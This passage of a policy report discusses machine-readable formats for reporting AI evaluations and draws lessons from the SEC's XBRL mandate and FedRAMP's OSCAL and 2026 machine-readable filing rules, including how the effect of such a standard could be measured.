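Nobody can measure how much shared formats improved solvers, but the sponsors of an AI format could collect evidence of its effects from the start. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), which NIST published but doesn't necessarily endorse, explains how. Lane found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and people often treat publishing a standard as the goal.

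Lane suggests that sponsors first write down how they expect the standard to work: what goes into developing it, what its developers do and produce, what users would then do differently, and what benefit should follow. For an evaluation format, sponsors might expect that AI developers will adopt it, their reports will then include the settings, other laboratories will be able to repeat more of the results, and auditors will find more mistakes in less time. Each step needs its own measure so that sponsors can see which one failed, for example if AI developers adopt the format but still leave out the settings.

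The effect of a standard is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so evaluators need a comparison group. Suppose that before the format appears, 30 per cent of reports from future adopters include the basic settings, and a year later 60 per cent do. Among other developers, the share rises from 10 to 25 per cent over the same period.

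| Comparison | Apparent effect of the format |
|---|---|
| Adopters before and after | 30 percentage points |
| Adopters and others, one year later | 35 percentage points |
| Adopters' improvement minus the others' improvement | 15 percentage points |

The last method, *difference in differences*, corrects for both the adopters' head start and the general improvement in reporting. It still assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. That may be wrong when adoption is voluntary, because the developers who sign up first may already have been working on better reports.

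Sponsors therefore need data from before the launch, such as Ghosh and colleagues' counts of missing settings. To measure adoption, Lane suggests counting downloads and citations, surveying possible users and checking whether published documents follow the standard. The last would be the most informative here. The number of records in Every Eval Ever would be a poor measure of adoption because many are copies of published results.

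Europe's simplified form for smaller companies offers another way to measure a format's effect. Only companies under a size limit will be allowed to use it, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below that limit, a method Lane mentions. But companies under the limit also face lower maximum fines, which might explain part of any difference.

### Prescribe a format now, or wait?

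The main argument for a common format is that it would make evaluations easier to compare. According to AISI, the international network expects agreement on good practice to do this, and the Canadian institute accepts that greater alignment would help. Another argument is that a common format would reduce costs. The European Union expects standards to reduce duplicate testing, documentation and reporting, especially for small companies, and Lane argues that companies save money when they need to meet only one standard, provided that it is widely adopted. These are reasonable predictions about standards in general, but none of these sources has measured the savings from a format for AI evaluations.

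ISED, however, warns that overly rigid approaches "risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation". European lawmakers had a similar concern about flexibility when they dropped the compulsory monitoring template, though the same regulation calls for more standards. Lane points out that AI standards often appear after the technology is in use, and that people may ignore a standard that is too complex or arrives too late.

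This caution is a weak reason to delay requiring fields that every evaluation needs, such as the model version, the number of questions and the number of runs. It makes more sense for the full list of settings, because a law that fixed that list today would probably leave out something as unexpected as the pandas version that changed HELM's questions, and the AI Act shows how long it can take to amend a law. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the current version of a format that a standards body maintains, so that adding a field would not take new legislation.

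Feakins and colleagues also worry about box-ticking, which is harder to prevent. The random samples in the European code help somewhat, because developers can't substitute stock phrases for a model's actual answers.

The danger of disclosing hazardous details depends mostly on who has access to a file, rather than on whether the file is machine-readable. The European documentation form already gives each group of readers its own level of detail, and a data format could do the same for individual fields. A complete log of answers about weapons would still need strong protection, because a thief could copy it in seconds.

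If a regulator made every developer adopt a format on the same day, there would be no comparison group for measuring the format's effects. Introducing it in stages, starting with a randomly chosen half of the developers, would give much clearer evidence, though the results would still be uncertain because so few developers build frontier models.

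## What did machine-readable filings do for regulators in other fields?

Solver developers adopted shared formats because they wanted to compete, but a regulator can order companies to file in one. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required this for company accounts since 2009. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, began requiring it under permanent rules in July 2026. For years before that, almost nobody used the format FedRAMP had helped to create.

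### One tagged figure

Suppose an annual report gives a company's revenue for 2025 as $812 million. In XBRL, the SEC's format, the figure looks like this:

```
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues" contextRef="FY2025"
  unitRef="usd" scale="6" decimals="-6">812</ix:nonFraction>
```

Someone reading the report in a browser sees only "812". The rest is for programs:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `name` | The definition, which is "Revenues" in the taxonomy, the official list of terms for US accounts |
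| `contextRef` | A pointer to an entry that names the company and the period, 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| `unitRef` | A pointer to the unit, US dollars |
| `scale` | Multiply the printed number by a million |
| `decimals` | The figure is accurate to the nearest million |

A program can collect the same item from thousands of reports and check some of the arithmetic, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. If the company leaves out the `scale` attribute, its revenue becomes $812. The file is still well-formed, but a comparison with last year's report would expose the mistake. These checks cannot establish whether customers owed the company the money. The auditor is responsible for checking that, but the SEC does not require auditors to vouch for the tags.

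In *Does It Add Up?* (2010), Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues tested the arithmetic of the first machine-readable filings and found errors in about a quarter of them.

A subtler problem is that companies can follow the format's rules and still make their accounts harder to compare by defining unnecessary tags. If the taxonomy has no suitable term, a company may create one, such as `acme:PlatformRevenue`. A program can read the tagged number but can't match it to a figure in another company's accounts. Some custom tags are justified because businesses differ. But in *Flex or Break?* (2011), Debreceny and colleagues examined custom tags in filings from April 2009 to June 2010 and judged 40 per cent of them unnecessary, since the taxonomy already had an equivalent term.

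### Did tagged accounts help anyone?

The SEC required the largest companies to tag their accounts starting in 2009, other large companies in 2010 and all the rest in 2011. Researchers could compare companies that had to tag their accounts with those that did not yet have to.

The SEC had hoped that cheaper data would help small investors catch up with large ones, but the first results were discouraging. If small investors had been catching up, the gap between the prices at which traders buy and sell a share should have narrowed, because it tends to widen when some traders know more than others. Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate*, found that the gap widened around the first adopters' annual reports and that small trades declined. They saw signs that the effect faded later. A plausible explanation is that investors who already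 had the software and staff to use the data gained first.

Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018) reached a more positive conclusion in *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions*. After the mandate, small investment firms responded more strongly to the news in annual reports, relative to large firms. The two findings are compatible, since small funds are still professional investors and may have gained while individual investors lost out.

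Evidence about enforcement is more indirect. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, found that companies avoided less tax once they had to tag their accounts. We would expect this if companies thought the tax authority could now examine their accounts more easily, but it doesn't show that officials caught anyone.

Companies pay for the tagging. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, put the average annual cost for very small listed companies at about $10,000 in 2014 and about $5,500 in 2017. The institute had helped to create XBRL, so it was not a neutral party. Small companies still sought relief, and in January 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have exempted many companies with revenue under $250 million, but it never became law. Few companies had joined the voluntary programme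 that the SEC ran from 2005, but nearly all tagged their accounts once they had to. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules and maintains the taxonomy, so the definitions and the tags change together.

### From a security rule to an assessor's finding

OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, comes from the US standards institute NIST. It describes *controls*, which are security measures such as locking an account after too many wrong passwords. NIST's *Layers and Models* sets out a stack of file types, each of which refers to the ones below it. Here is how they might treat the password control, which NIST calls AC-7:

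| File | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Catalog | AC-7: limit failed logins to a set number, with the number left blank |
| Profile | AC-7 applies to services of this class |
| System security plan | The limit is five, and the login service enforces it |
| Assessment plan | The assessor will enter wrong passwords on every login page |
| Assessment results | The mobile page accepted a sixth attempt, so the objective is not satisfied |
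| Plan of action | The provider will repair the mobile page by 1 March |

The results file separates an *observation*, what the assessor saw, from a *finding*, what the assessor concluded. According to NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, results must point to an assessment plan, and the plan identifies the system. A program can therefore trace the failed login to the wording of AC-7 and list every required control that the security plan omits. Each file also gets a new identifier and time stamp whenever its content changes, so software can detect that a provider rewrote its plan after the assessor's visit.

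The YAML safety argument had the same structure, with one important difference. Its developer wrote the top claim, whereas this claim comes from a catalogue that every provider and assessor shares. The assessor still has to decide whether the objective is satisfied, and a careless assessor who never tried the mobile page would produce a file as tidy as a careful assessor's.

### A format that nobody filed in

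Government security plans have often gone unread for decades. When FedRAMP proposed requiring machine-readable filings in January 2026, it quoted NIST reviewers who had wondered in 1990 whether agencies' plans were "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP added that the plans providers filed in 2026, which people wrote and read by hand, were at best a minor improvement on a template from 1998.

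OSCAL was supposed to change this. FedRAMP says its joint work with NIST began in 2016. *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), a presentation by the OSCAL Foundation, the industry group that now supports the format, gives 2018. Version 1.0.0 came out in 2021, and FedRAMP received the first filings in 2022. In 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorizations under its traditional process, Rev5, and no provider used OSCAL. The first pilot of its new process, 20x, required some kind of machine-readable material, but none of the formal participants used OSCAL either.

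People told the foundation that OSCAL was technically viable but too complex and very hard to adopt, with too few tools. They valued its flexibility but complained that it made the format ambiguous. FedRAMP blamed a chicken-and-egg problem, in which agencies had no reason to buy software that reads OSCAL files until providers produced them, and providers had no reason to produce files that no agency could read. SMT-LIB's founders faced the same difficulty and overcame it with a competition.

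In January, FedRAMP proposed making machine-readable filings mandatory. It would have refused new Rev5 applications in any other form from 30 September 2026 and, a year later, revoked the approval of existing services that had not converted. The proposal was more flexible about which format to use. Five certified providers could agree on an alternative to OSCAL and have it approved, and FedRAMP would drop any format that nobody adopted within a year.

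Most commenters had deep concerns about the complexity, and almost all asked for more time. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (March 2026) softened the requirements and moved the deadlines into 2027. FedRAMP would not build software to help providers, because that would take several years and at least three to five times its budget. Industry would have to supply and pay for the tools, with the OSCAL Foundation among the bodies maintaining templates.

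### What providers must file now

The final rules appeared on 24 June 2026. FedRAMP publishes them as data too, and DWT's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that only the machine-readable version is authoritative. Except at the entry level, every provider must replace its security plan with a *Security Decision Record*, in JSON as well as in a form people can read. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) gives these starting dates:

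| Process | New applicants | Services already approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20x | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Rev5 | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |

Services already approved have until the first independent assessment that starts after their date. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

For each rule, the record must explain how the provider follows it, or why it doesn't and what risk that creates for customers. It must also include an independent assessor's verification that the measure is appropriate and validation that it works. The rule on file formats requires JSON that is valid against FedRAMP's own schemas (FedRAMP, 2026). The rule doesn't mention OSCAL, so providers may never need to write it. Agencies must still have tools that can read and write both OSCAL and JSON (FedRAMP, 2026), and each agency still decides for itself whether to use a service.

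The new schemas are much simpler than OSCAL. In the schema that FedRAMP (2026) issued with the rules, a provider can state a control's identifier, settings and status, and describe the rest in free text. But this first version mistakenly defined these entries under labels that have no meaning in JSON Schema, the language the file is written in. Validators normally ignore such labels, so a record whose list of requirements contained only the number 42 would have passed. The schema's list of statuses also differed from the one in the rules, which allow "Planned" and "Not Applicable". FedRAMP (2026), the programme's log of changes, records corrections to the schemas on 14 July and a free validator the next day.

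Even with a faultless schema, people would still have to interpret the important parts. US law defines machine-readable data as data that a computer can process without human help and without losing any meaning. A paragraph about how a company manages passwords doesn't meet that definition just because it is in a JSON field.

20x takes a better approach by replacing paragraphs with measurements. Providers report on *Key Security Indicators*, and for a mid-level service (Class C) the record must include each metric's daily values for up to a year, where available. A program can plot these values and detect a sudden drop. An assessor still has to confirm that the measurement shows what the provider says it does.

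Few services have full FedRAMP 20x certification so far. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to win a Class C certification that fully complied with the new rules. Seven services had the entry-level Class A. Another 26 or so, including ChatGPT, had certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 products, some of them Anthropic's, were in the queue. A July test of providers' contact details covered 662 approved services, so full 20x certifications make up little more than 1 per cent of the total. This is unsurprising, since the deadlines for everyone else have yet to arrive. The certifications cover the security of the cloud service, not the behaviour of the AI model that runs on it.

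That contact test was the first with immediate penalties, and it only required providers to answer an email. FedRAMP reports that 99 per cent did. The other ten services faced losing their certification.

### Approval got faster, but not because of the format

At the start of the 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP's final review took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. By the end of the year, FedRAMP had cut this to under 30 days and completed 131 Rev5 authorizations, when it had planned for 50 (FedRAMP, 2025). GSA, which runs the programme, credited a modernisation effort that included cutting documentation and enabling automation (GSA, 2025).

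The timing doesn't support much of a role for automation. Nearly all of the services in the total were Rev5 services, which filed ordinary documents, and none of those used OSCAL. FedRAMP's own account gives two other causes. It moved nearly its entire staff onto the backlog of almost 90 services, and its board changed the purpose of the review from trying to eliminate all risk to making sure agencies had the information to judge the risk themselves. Both changes would speed up reviews in any format. The 30 days also cover only the last stage of a process that new entrants had expected to take two to three years.

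The first 20x pilot is a more direct test because its filings were machine-readable, and the reviewers were still the bottleneck. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete applications in the summer of 2025, of which staff finished reviewing 13 during that phase. Unexpected demand and a government shutdown caused the delay. The full process is now open and may well prove quicker than Rev5, but with eight certifications it is too early to tell.

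Speed is also a poor measure of success if reviewers approve things they shouldn't. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that Microsoft failed for years to fully explain how one of its largest cloud products protects sensitive data moving between servers. Government reviewers could not vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP still approved it. A compulsory schema field for that explanation would have made the gap easier to see, but the reviewers already knew about it.

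### The definitions came first

In both cases the regulator applied a file format to concepts that a profession had been debating for decades. American accountants had rules for when a sale counts as revenue long before companies could tag revenue in a machine-readable filing. NIST published its catalogue of security controls in 2005, more than ten years before it began work on OSCAL. Assessors might disagree about whether a company had complied with AC-7, the control on failed logins, but they agreed on what a failed login was.

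AI developers have no such catalogue for most of what a regulator would want to know. If a government created an official `HarmfulResponseRate` tag, developers could file figures under it that measured different things but looked comparable. That would be worse than a custom tag in a set of accounts, such as `acme:PlatformRevenue`, because readers can at least tell from the custom tag that the figure may not be comparable. Readers can likewise see the gaps in Every Eval Ever's records.

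FedRAMP noticed a problem with putting minimums in shared definitions. When it required providers to do something at least every 30 days, for example, almost none tried to do better, even if their commercial services did the same thing daily. It has therefore removed most of these values from the Rev5 rules and now expects providers to state what they actually do. Agencies can still compare the answers because they use the same units of time. If an AI regulator did this with the developer's 10 per cent limit on harmful answers, it could not compare the resulting percentages, because they would have no common unit.
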